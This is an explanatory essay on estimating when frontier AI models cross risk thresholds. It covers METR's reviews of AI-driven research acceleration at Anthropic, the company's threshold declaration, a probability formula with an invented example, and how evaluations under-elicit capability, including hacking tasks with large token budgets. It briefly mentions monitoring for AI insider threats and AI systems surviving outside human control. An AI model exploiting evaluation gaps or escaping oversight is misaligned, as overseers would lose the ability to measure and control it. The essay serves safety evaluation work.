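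In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its claim that catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. METR's reviewers also saw some non-public material. They thought the survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, the coarseness and framing of its questions, and the respondents' calibration. METR published the review and an updated version in May, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match the changes they had discussed.

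If 17% of Anthropic's researchers believed that Opus 4.6 could become a replacement, a random sample of 16 would still include none of them about one time in twenty. Colleagues who use the same model on the same projects and discuss it with each other are also not independent sources. Surveying more of them would reduce the sampling error but do little about this lack of independence.

The yes-or-no question also did not measure how confident respondents were. "Drop-in replacement" is a demanding standard, and a model could do nine-tenths of a junior researcher's work without meeting it. Respondents who worried about such a model had no way to report that concern.

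In April 2026, Anthropic changed the form of the answers in its survey about Claude Mythos Preview. Of 18 respondents, one thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four thought the model had a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it did not do so.

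Such conversations can clear up misunderstandings, but they can also bias the result if the interviewers follow up mainly with the people who gave the alarming answer. Those people may change their minds, while those who said no are never asked whether they were too confident. Leaving the Mythos Preview answers unchanged at least avoided this bias.

Four out of 18 is a count of people who held a certain view, so it can't be read as a 22% chance of crossing. The average forecast would also depend on what everyone else thought. Suppose the one who already saw a replacement would have said 90%, the four 50%, and the remaining 13 5%. The average would be about 20%. If those 13 would have said 30% instead, it would be about 38%. Asking every respondent for a percentage would have provided the actual average with almost no extra effort.

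Between the two surveys, version 3.0 of the policy had also raised the threshold to two years of AI progress in one year. Replacing an entry-level researcher is a much lower threshold, so a firm no would have been good evidence that Mythos Preview was below the new one. A yes, or a 50%, was harder to interpret, because a company could replace its junior researchers without doubling its pace of progress.

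Staff also estimated how much more productive the model made them, and for Mythos Preview their answers averaged about fourfold. Anthropic took this seriously and found it consistent with its own experience. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research says that, on a straightforward reading, Anthropic would be equally well off with no AI help if every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding, without burning out. Redwood considered a speed-up of that kind very unlikely.

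The fourfold figure matters because it can be converted into an estimate of how close the company was to doubling its progress, as Cotra (2026) does in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in its investigation of Anthropic, and presents the argument as a personal view.

The first step is to separate gains in computing power from gains in algorithms. In Anthropic's example, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year instead of the usual ninefold. A normal year brings a threefold gain from each source. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to supply a 27-fold gain, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Doubling overall progress therefore means that researchers improve algorithms roughly three times as fast. Cotra gives a range of two to three times because the size of the overall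 speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

The second step is to estimate how much labour faster algorithmic progress would require. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and in Cotra's simple model labour and experiments matter equally, so the pace of discovery rises with the square root of each. With the same computing power, doubling the pace therefore takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

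Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new speed. Cotra estimates a labour speed-up of perhaps ten times after several months, but calls the figure very uncertain.

On this arithmetic, a true fourfold speed-up in April would have put Anthropic at the low end of what doubling requires. By November, according to Cotra, staff were informally reporting a speed-up of about twelvefold from internal models, which is surprisingly close to the estimate of ten. The agreement is some evidence, but it rests on the same kind of self-report that Redwood Research doubted when the reported speed-up was only fourfold.

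In June, METR (2026), an outside evaluator, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before in METR's tests, but it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR judged it unlikely that Mythos 5 could fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Although the tasks were built for the purpose, they were too easy to place an upper limit on the model's abilities, the same problem that had led Anthropic to use surveys. METR therefore also relied on trends and a little extra information from Anthropic to reach its judgement.

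### The automated-research threshold, late 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, lets the company declare the threshold met even if no model replaces its research staff, provided it can "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to speed up progress even more.

The doubling is relative to two baselines. Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest progress it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The second baseline can decide the outcome, because a fast period with an ordinary cause, such as a large new supply of chips, raises the speed that later progress must reach.

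Anthropic included expectations because a capabilities index rises only once a new model exists, months after the research that produced it. Zinner points out that a company that waited for the benchmark trend would make its safety decision after the work that decision was supposed to govern.

#### The August report and its private version

The August Risk Report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July. By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the company's production code, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but by less than a factor of two, based on leading indicators. It was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up had come from causes other than AI, although it believed its models had since become key to sustaining the pace.

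The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view in that version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The company's central estimate was just under two, and it thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

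With a best estimate of 1.97 and any real uncertainty around it, the chance that the true figure was above two is close to a half. Anthropic thought its estimate leaned high, so its own probability was presumably lower, perhaps 30% or 40%. "Less than a factor of two" is a fair summary of the central estimate, but it suggests that the company was below the threshold. If Anthropic had published the probability, readers would have known in August that the company might already have crossed the threshold.

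In its review of the August report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but still found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. These conclusions are compatible because the threshold is an early warning, which a company can cross well before a catastrophe becomes likely. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by 15 July. Together, these views suggest a probability that is below 50% but not negligible, and they are too loosely worded to support a more precise estimate.

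#### METR's October estimate

METR published a second, larger study on the same day, 5 November. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held around fifteen interviews and went through internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic except free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

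METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind the estimate, which come mainly from the AECI, Anthropic's capabilities index.

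| Estimate | Basis | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August, public version | Leading indicators | Less than 2 |
| METR, from the private August figures | One leading indicator | 1.97 |
| METR, October, main calculation | AECI scores since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, October, other ways of analysing the data | AECI scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, October, all developers | Index scores including other companies' models | 1.4 |
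| METR, October, overall judgement | All the evidence, much of it redacted | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

Treating the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as a rough bell curve on a logarithmic scale gives about a 40% chance that the true ratio is above two. This estimate accounts only for statistical noise in the scores. The ratio also depends on choices that analysts could reasonably make differently, such as where to start the comparison, as the range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows.

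The figure of 1.4 for all developers is the hardest to reconcile with a doubling. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would exaggerate the change since then. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would distort a trend based on all companies' models. If the first explanation is right, Anthropic was further from the threshold in October than the main calculation implies.

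Even a confident finding that the pace had doubled would have met only the first condition. METR guessed that AI had caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but described that judgement as substantially uncertain. It also thought that causes other than AI had probably influenced the jump in late 2025. Anthropic has to measure the doubling against the "fastest extended progress". If the faster pace began without much help from AI and lasted for three generations of models, it becomes that baseline, and the ratio of current progress to it shrinks. If it was a short spurt that AI then prolonged, the older, slower baseline stands.

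Readers of METR's assessment drew firmer conclusions than METR did. Cotra thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. This need not contradict the researchers who leaned against a crossing, since they were judging the position on 15 July and Cotra had evidence up to October. Mowshowitz (2026) found the result unsurprising in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary whose title refers to recursive self-improvement, or AI that speeds up its own development. In late September, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and an estimate of about 1.7 followed in the card for a Haiku model. Adding unreleased models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. It also made it hard to maintain, as one could from public models alone, that Mythos had been a single jump and that progress was otherwise no faster than before.

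Some experienced forecasters had expected much less. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team did not foresee a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If the true figure is near two, Greenblatt was far off despite studying the question closely. Outsiders lacked the internal scores, but the people who had them were not much quicker, as Anthropic's statements to investors later confirmed that autumn.

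News reports simplified METR's finding. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens by saying that AI systems are developing "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. That is METR's central judgement, but the phrase leaves out that METR thought 1.3 times as quickly was possible.

#### Three filings in sixteen days

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, which in the United States requires filing a registration statement that describes the risks to investors. In the original filing on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In an amendment on 2 November, it added that it had already failed to notice one in time. It also said in the amendment that it "may imminently meet" the threshold and that it had not designated any current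 model as exceeding it.

On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It did not think the model was close to replacing its whole research staff. The next day, Anthropic declared the threshold met in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It based this determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Anthropic also removed the sentence saying that it had not designated any current model.

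The system card and the filing are compatible, since the first is about one model and the second is about where the company expected its research to go. Still, eight days separate "may imminently meet" from "have met", and Anthropic did not explain in the filing what had changed. METR's two reports came out in between and may have influenced the decision, although Anthropic had shared the underlying data with METR and could have drawn the same conclusions earlier. Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

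This was the most consequential of the four forecasts, and the vaguest. In 2024 Anthropic's teams had specified a period, an amount of effort and a percentage. In November 2026 the company did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, when it expected this or how confident it was. Its declaration was consistent with expecting a doubling by January or by the end of 2027, and with 55% or 95% confidence.

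Anthropic initially responded by saying it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports. Its policy lists plans for this threshold, such as ambitious security research and an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company would log all critical AI-development activity and use AI to search the logs for threats from human or AI insiders. The company also plans to submit its Risk Reports to at least one disinterested outside expert.

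Whether the stronger duties apply depends on details that Anthropic left open. Its policy requires a full external review when a Risk Report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. The November determination was based on models that did not yet exist or that Anthropic had not identified, so it may not trigger this duty if the policy is read literally. The conditional promise to delay development depends partly on whether Anthropic "will imminently develop" such a model, which outsiders cannot check without a date for the expected acceleration.

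#### What the redactions removed

METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. Some of the removed material was so sensitive that METR found it difficult to describe what was missing. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

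According to Cotra, the missing material includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing acceleration to AI. This attribution is one of the conditions for crossing the threshold, but without those reasons the public cannot judge the 80% figure. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Without it, readers lack much of what they would need to judge whether the trend is likely to lead to still faster progress. Public numbers are available only for the condition about the rate itself.

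METR reports that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it. An outsider who saw all the evidence might well have estimated a wide range too. But Anthropic could have published its own probability, and the date it applied to, without revealing any training method.

The redactions also cover "forecasts of metrics for future models", which shows that Anthropic makes quantitative forecasts of its next models' performance. They are the predictions most relevant to the November determination. METR's staff had access to predicted metrics for at least one future model while they worked at the company but could not publish them.

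## How is the probability worked out from a test result?

A developer that can predict its next model's score, as Anthropic evidently does, has most of what it needs to estimate the probability of crossing a threshold. It also needs to know how far off that prediction might be and where the threshold lies on the same scale. The calculation is short, and most of the difficulty is in choosing the inputs.

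### The formula

Capability at the next test is the sum of four quantities:

- the score that evaluators measured today
- the measurement error in that score
- the elicitation gap
- growth over the test interval

The crossing probability is approximately the chance that this sum exceeds the threshold at the end of the interval. A model could cross the threshold earlier, but a developer's strongest model rarely gets weaker, so the chance of crossing at any time during the interval is almost the same.

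Time horizons are easier to work with in doublings than in hours, because steady exponential growth adds the same number of doublings every month, and an error of a factor of two is one doubling whether the score is 2 hours or 20. The number of doublings between two horizons is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio.

If the three uncertain quantities are independent and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the probability is:

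P = Φ( (M + G + R − T) / √(a² + b² + c²) )

M is the measured score, T is the threshold, G is the average elicitation gap, and R is the average growth over the interval. Measurement error has no term in the top line because its average is assumed to be zero. The letters a, b and c are the standard deviations of the measurement error, the gap and the growth. About two-thirds of outcomes fall within one standard deviation of the average.

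The numerator is how far past the threshold the model will probably be, and the denominator is the uncertainty about that distance. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns their ratio into a probability, so a ratio of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 84% and −1 gives 16%. Leaving out R and c gives the probability that today's model is above the threshold.

### An invented example

Suppose a model has a measured time horizon of 16 hours and the threshold is 40 hours. The distance between them is log₂(40/16), or 1.32 doublings.

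A reasonable standard deviation for the measurement error is 0.5 doublings. METR (2026) wrote in a January note on the limits of its method that its error bars had historically been about a factor of two, or one doubling, in each direction. Those are 95% intervals, which extend about two standard deviations either side, so one standard deviation is about half a doubling.

The calculation assumes that the elicitation gap averages 0.5 doublings, with a standard deviation of 0.4, so a skilled user could typically get the model through tasks about 1.4 times as long as the test suggested. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported one doubling about every 3.6 months, which is 1.11 doublings in four months. The assumed standard deviation for this growth is 0.5 doublings.

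Today, the model's expected capability is 0.5 doublings above its measured score and 0.82 doublings below the threshold. The combined standard deviation is √(0.25 + 0.16), or 0.64 doublings. The expected capability is therefore 1.28 standard deviations below the threshold, so the probability that the model is already above the threshold is about 10%.

The developer's best model is expected to be 0.29 doublings over the threshold by a test four months later. The standard deviation is then √(0.25 + 0.16 + 0.25), or 0.81. Dividing 0.29 by 0.81 gives a ratio of 0.36, which corresponds to a probability of about 64% that the model is over the threshold. An evaluator could therefore be fairly confident that today's model is below the threshold and still expect a crossing before the next test.

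If the test comes after two months instead of four, the probability is about 36%. This assumes that the variance of growth (the square of its standard deviation) also halves, as it would if each month's growth were independent of the others'. If the uncertainty is mainly about the underlying trend, the standard deviation halves instead, and the probability is 35%.

The estimate can also include a 10% chance of a sudden jump of two extra doublings. Such a jump would almost certainly take the model over the threshold, so the four-month probability becomes 0.9 × 64% + 0.1 × 99.8%, or about 67%. The same 10% chance raises the two-month probability to about 42%. But a jump is presumably less likely in a shorter period, and a 5% chance would give 39%.

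The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Already above today | Above by the next test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 64% |
| Next test after two months | 10% | 36% |
| 10% chance of a two-doubling jump | 10% | 67% |
| Standard deviation of measurement error 0.9 | 20% | 60% |
| Average elicitation gap of zero | 2% | 40% |
| Average elicitation gap of one doubling | 31% | 83% |
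| One doubling every 6.5 months | 10% | 40% |
| Threshold at 20 hours | 61% | 94% |
| Threshold at 80 hours | 0.2% | 19% |

The location of the threshold matters most. If evaluators misplace it by a factor of two, the four-month probability could be anywhere from 19% to 94%. The elicitation gap and the growth rate each change the probability by about 20 percentage points or more. The alternative growth rate in the table is realistic, since METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 6.5 months from its full series of models and 4.3 months from those since 2023.

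The larger measurement error is realistic too. METR's January note gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That interval spans about 3.5 doublings, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.9 doublings. Using this larger error doubles the chance that the current model is over the threshold but slightly lowers the four-month figure, because extra uncertainty pulls every probability towards 50%. A developer that becomes less sure of its tests may therefore report a lower crossing probability, but that does not justify less caution.

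### Where the threshold lies on the scale

Risk thresholds are rarely defined as test scores. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), for example, defines them by how much more severe harm someone could do with a model than with the tools already available. Somebody has to judge which test score corresponds to the threshold, and the answer may change as those tools improve.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has had trouble with this step even for software, where measurement is relatively good. Its threshold is the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading developer would rather lose all its human software engineers than lose the AI. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive.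 That is a difference of 1.58 doublings, more than the distance to the threshold in the example. At Kokotajlo's estimate of one doubling every four months, it moves the forecast crossing about six months earlier, without any change in what the models can do.

By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead were unsure which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is 2 today, that it will be 20 at the threshold, and that the part above 1 doubles every five months. That part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so an Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

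This scale makes the threshold easier to place but the starting point harder. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April, while a METR study found as little as 1.04. METR thought its figure was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Starting from 4 would shorten Kokotajlo's 21 months to 13, and starting from 1.04 would lengthen them to 44.

Another option is to define the threshold directly on a measured scale. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a threshold for AI research that a developer crosses when its models improve at least five times as fast as a baseline rate. The rate is the rise in capability score from one frontier model to a later one, divided by the time between them, which must be at least three months. Nobody has to translate a description into a score, but people can still disagree about whether five times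 the baseline is the right safety threshold. Over short periods, a rate is also noisier than a single score because it depends on errors in two scores.

Evaluators must also specify how reliable the model has to be. METR models the chance of success on a task as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the task's length in skilled-human time, h is the 50% time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its 50% horizon. Suppose an attacker in the example needs 80% success on 40-hour tasks. The threshold is then a 50% horizon of 160 hours, two doublings further away, and the four-month probability falls from 64% to about 2%. Two evaluators who both write "40 hours" could be that far apart.

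Each doubling of the time horizon may not be an equal step in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and estimated from the data, rather than assuming, how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose in close to a straight line with the logarithm of human time. This supports counting in doublings for a model with a 16-hour time horizon, at least up to the length of the longest tasks.

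Evaluators who can't settle on one threshold can give it a standard deviation and add the square of that to the terms under the square root. A standard deviation of one doubling means they see about a two-thirds chance that the threshold lies between 20 and 80 hours. The chance that today's model is already above the threshold then rises from 10% to 24%, and the four-month figure falls to 59%. The 24% better reflects the uncertainty in most real thresholds, and it is high enough that reporting the model as simply "below" would seem overconfident.

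### Bias, shared errors and surprises

Measurement errors may not average out to zero. In March, METR (2026) examined how its choice of methods affected its time horizon estimates. Its suite had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, so the 40-hour threshold in the example would be longer than any of them. Small groups of tasks could also change the estimates substantially. Leaving out the public tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's estimate from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because they included a few optimisation tasks on which the model did very well.

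METR also has to estimate how long tasks take people, and it used a researcher's guess where it had no successful timed attempt. About 80% of these guesses were within a factor of four of the true length. Because the estimates are noisy, the longest ones are likely to be too high, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. One rough correction would lower those horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

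A 30% reduction is 0.51 doublings, enough to cancel the elicitation gap in the example. The chance that today's model is above the threshold would fall to 2%, and the four-month figure to 39%. But other corrections raise the models' horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for failed human attempts, which suggest that a task is longer than the successful times imply, and this raised the horizons by 28–47%. Since plausible corrections go in both directions, an average error of zero is a fair starting point, but the margin around it should be wider than METR's published intervals, which leave out noise in the task lengths.

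The errors are also partly shared between models, because successive models take the same tests. When METR removed seven problematic tasks from its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, the horizons of that model and its predecessor, GPT-5, both rose by about 28%. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Evaluators therefore know the growth rate better than the current level, and testing more models on the same tasks does not average out the shared error.

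How much a shared error matters depends on how evaluators define the threshold. If they define it as a score on the same test, such as twice GPT-5's score, much of the error affects both the model's score and the threshold, so it cancels. If they define it as a real-world requirement, such as the length of project an attacker would need to finish, none of the error cancels.

The formula also treats the measurement error and the elicitation gap as independent. If a test has faulty tasks and evaluators also elicited the model badly, both errors understate the model's capability. A correlation of 0.5 between the two errors would raise the chance that today's model is above the threshold from 10% to 15%.

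Large surprises are probably more common than a normal distribution implies, and they affect the estimate most when the threshold is far away. With the threshold at 160 hours, the example gives a four-month probability of 1.8%. Adding the same 10% chance of a two-doubling jump raises that to 8%, but it raised the original 64% by only three points. A very low crossing probability therefore depends almost entirely on how likely evaluators think a jump is.

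The AI Futures Project had a surprise of this kind when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's October assessment of Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the group's model-based forecasts had given a speed-up that large by November a probability below 4%. This could have been chance, but the forecast was more likely too narrow.

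With simulation, evaluators don't have to assume normal distributions. A computer draws each quantity at random from a distribution the evaluators choose, adds the draws together, repeats this thousands of times and calculates the share of totals above the threshold. Forecasters already use simulations to estimate when AI will reach milestones. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a median of late 2032 for AI automating more than 99% of AI research and development. The share of runs that reach a milestone before the next test is a crossing probability, although it still depends on the chosen distributions.

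### When a test gives only a lower bound

When a model saturates a test, the score is only a lower bound on the model's capability. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A model with a measured horizon of 16 hours on that suite might have a true horizon of 20 or 60 hours. Entering 16 hours as the measured score with a symmetrical error would understate the chance of a crossing, because the true horizon is more likely to be above 16 hours than below it.

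Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a mathematical model for tests of this kind. They rank tests by the level of danger each can reveal and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate. A test can miss a danger but never invent one, so the estimate can only be too low. The probability that testing detects a crossing is

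1 − exp( −∫ r(u) du )

where the integral runs from the threshold to the model's true level. The function r(u) is the sensitivity of the tests at danger level u. It is high where evaluators have many good tests and zero where they have none.

If the sensitivity is a constant 1 per doubling, evaluators have a 39% chance of catching a model half a doubling over the threshold and an 86% chance of catching one two doublings over. On average, the estimate is about one doubling below the true level. Suppose that before testing, evaluators thought there was a 30% chance that a model was half a doubling over the threshold and a 70% chance that it was below. If the test finds no crossing, Bayes' rule lowers the 30% only to 21%, because the test had a 61% chance of missing a crossing of that size.

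The sensitivity is hard to estimate, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge, but the model shows why a developer needs tests above the threshold as well as below it. If every test is too easy, r is zero above the threshold, and a high score is no evidence against a crossing.

### Asking for the parts separately

Many dangers can't be measured in doublings. For example, no one knows how many doublings of virology skill separate Mythos 5.1 from a world-leading expert. For biological thresholds, it may be simpler to ask experts for a few probabilities and combine them.

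Suppose the experts give a 10% chance that today's model is already above the threshold. If it is not, they see an 80% chance that the developer finishes a new model before the next test, and a 60% chance that such a model crosses. Without a new model, they see a 10% chance that better tools push the current one over. The crossing probability is:

0.10 + 0.90 × (0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.10) = 0.55

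Each question is conditional on the answers before it, which avoids the double counting that comes from adding the component probabilities. The 60% applies only to a new model from a developer whose current model is below the threshold. An expert who forgets that condition will give too high a number.

Splitting the question too finely can make the estimate too low. Five steps with an 80% chance each multiply to 33%, so a long enough list of necessary steps can make almost anything look unlikely, especially if it leaves out other routes to the same result. Four questions are probably enough here.

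Splitting the estimate this way lets people see where they disagree and update one part without redoing the rest. If the developer postpones its new model until after the next test, the 80% becomes zero and the total falls from 55% to 19%. The numerical example can be split the same way, into a 10% chance that the model is already above the threshold and, if it isn't, a 60% chance of a crossing in the next four months, which gives 64%.

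### METR's calculation for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

The closest published calculation is in METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR wanted an upper bound on what OpenAI's models might be able to do over the following six months. The model's measured time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

METR used a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing random samples from its own data and redoing the analysis on each. Every sample produced both a current horizon for the model and a past growth rate for OpenAI's models, so the result reflected any correlation between errors in the two. METR projected each pair forward and took the 97.5th percentile for each future date. The figure for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, meaning that METR estimated a 2.5% chance of a longer horizon at that date if the trend held.

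METR also moved the starting point 60 days earlier, in case OpenAI had been using equally capable models internally before the release. In the invented example, if the developer's internal models were two months ahead of its released ones, the probability that its best internal model was already over the threshold would be 36% instead of 10%, rising to about 83% instead of 64% by the next test.

METR judged that most reasonable extrapolations of its data gave an upper bound below 20 hours, and that even 20 hours was too little for the catastrophic risks it was considering (AI research speeding up more than tenfold, and AI systems surviving on their own outside human control). It supported that judgement by noting that AI agents usually do worse on messy real-world work than on benchmarks. METR therefore didn't have to say exactly where the threshold was. This approach is sensible when a model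 is far below an uncertain threshold, but when a model is close, evaluators need a best estimate as well as a bound.

METR's calculation had no separate term for the elicitation gap. METR compared its own tools and working steps with alternatives, which did no better, and relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR also warned that an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend, but it gave no probability for such a break. If it had put a 5% chance on a break large enough to pass 13 hours 25 minutes, the total probability of passing that mark would have been about 7%, with roughly two-thirds of it coming from the break.

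## How much capability do evaluations fail to bring out?

METR found little sign of an elicitation gap in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but the gap can be much larger in computer hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran models on self-contained hacking tasks with different limits on tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the best recent models had a time horizon, measured at 80% success instead of the usual 50%, of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Raising the token limit alone therefore added 2.8 doublings, more than five times the average gap in the invented example.

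### Prompting and tools

In 2023, the usual worry was that evaluators would test a model on its own and miss what it could do with a web browser or a better prompt. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measured the gains from such additions in a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If adding a browser raises a model's score on a benchmark as much as training it with five times the compute would, the browser has a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on that benchmark.

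They used published results for fourteen techniques and ran no experiments themselves. Most techniques had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. Asking a model to reason step by step gave a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks. Generating 100 solutions and having a second model pick the best gave a gain of more than 26 on a maths benchmark. Fine-tuning a model to use a technique typically cost less than 1% of the original training, but running the model with the technique could cost a hundred times as much as running it without.

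These figures make Anthropic's old sixfold safety buffer look small. Some of Anthropic's 2024 tests lacked step-by-step reasoning, and adding that alone could have used up the buffer. But the gains were measured on particular benchmarks and older models, and a large gain in maths is weak evidence of a similar gain in virology. Current models also reason step by step without prompting, so their scores already include that gain. Davidson and colleagues expected researchers to keep finding new techniques and combining them, so they recommended a safety buffer.

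The most striking case since then is Project Naptime, which improved on GPT-4 Turbo's original hacking score roughly fourteenfold. Both the Naptime team and the team that ran the original tests were outside OpenAI, so the case shows that one outside group can get far more from a model than another, but not that outsiders can outdo the developer. Jumps that large are probably unusual. Barnett and Thiergart note that on other benchmarks, the same model's score often rises steadily as people find better ways to use it.

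Evaluators can reduce this part of the gap by practising on other tasks first. METR tries a new model on a small development set, where it chooses among several sets of tools and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger test set. Keeping the two sets separate matters because tuning the tools on the test tasks would inflate the score. The process takes at least one or two weeks, while an attacker may have months.

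### Computing budgets

A token limit works like a time limit in an exam. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) measured what happens when evaluators relax it. The team, mostly from AISI, ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with ten attempts at every task. Models could summarise their earlier work and carry on when they filled their working memory, and they could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. They were told whether each answer was right in only half the attempts.

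| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | Raised limit | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

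The gains in the two software rows are small partly because the original limits were already generous. TerminalBench scores were still rising for all six models at 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, a limit more than 600 times higher made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, because the team used only 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models.

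Models perform much better on hacking tasks when they have larger token budgets. In tests for AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of the tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI also ran seven models on two simulated networks, where an attacker has to link many steps together. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and AISI saw no plateau. Getting this improvement took no particular technical skill, so even an amateur with some money could do it.

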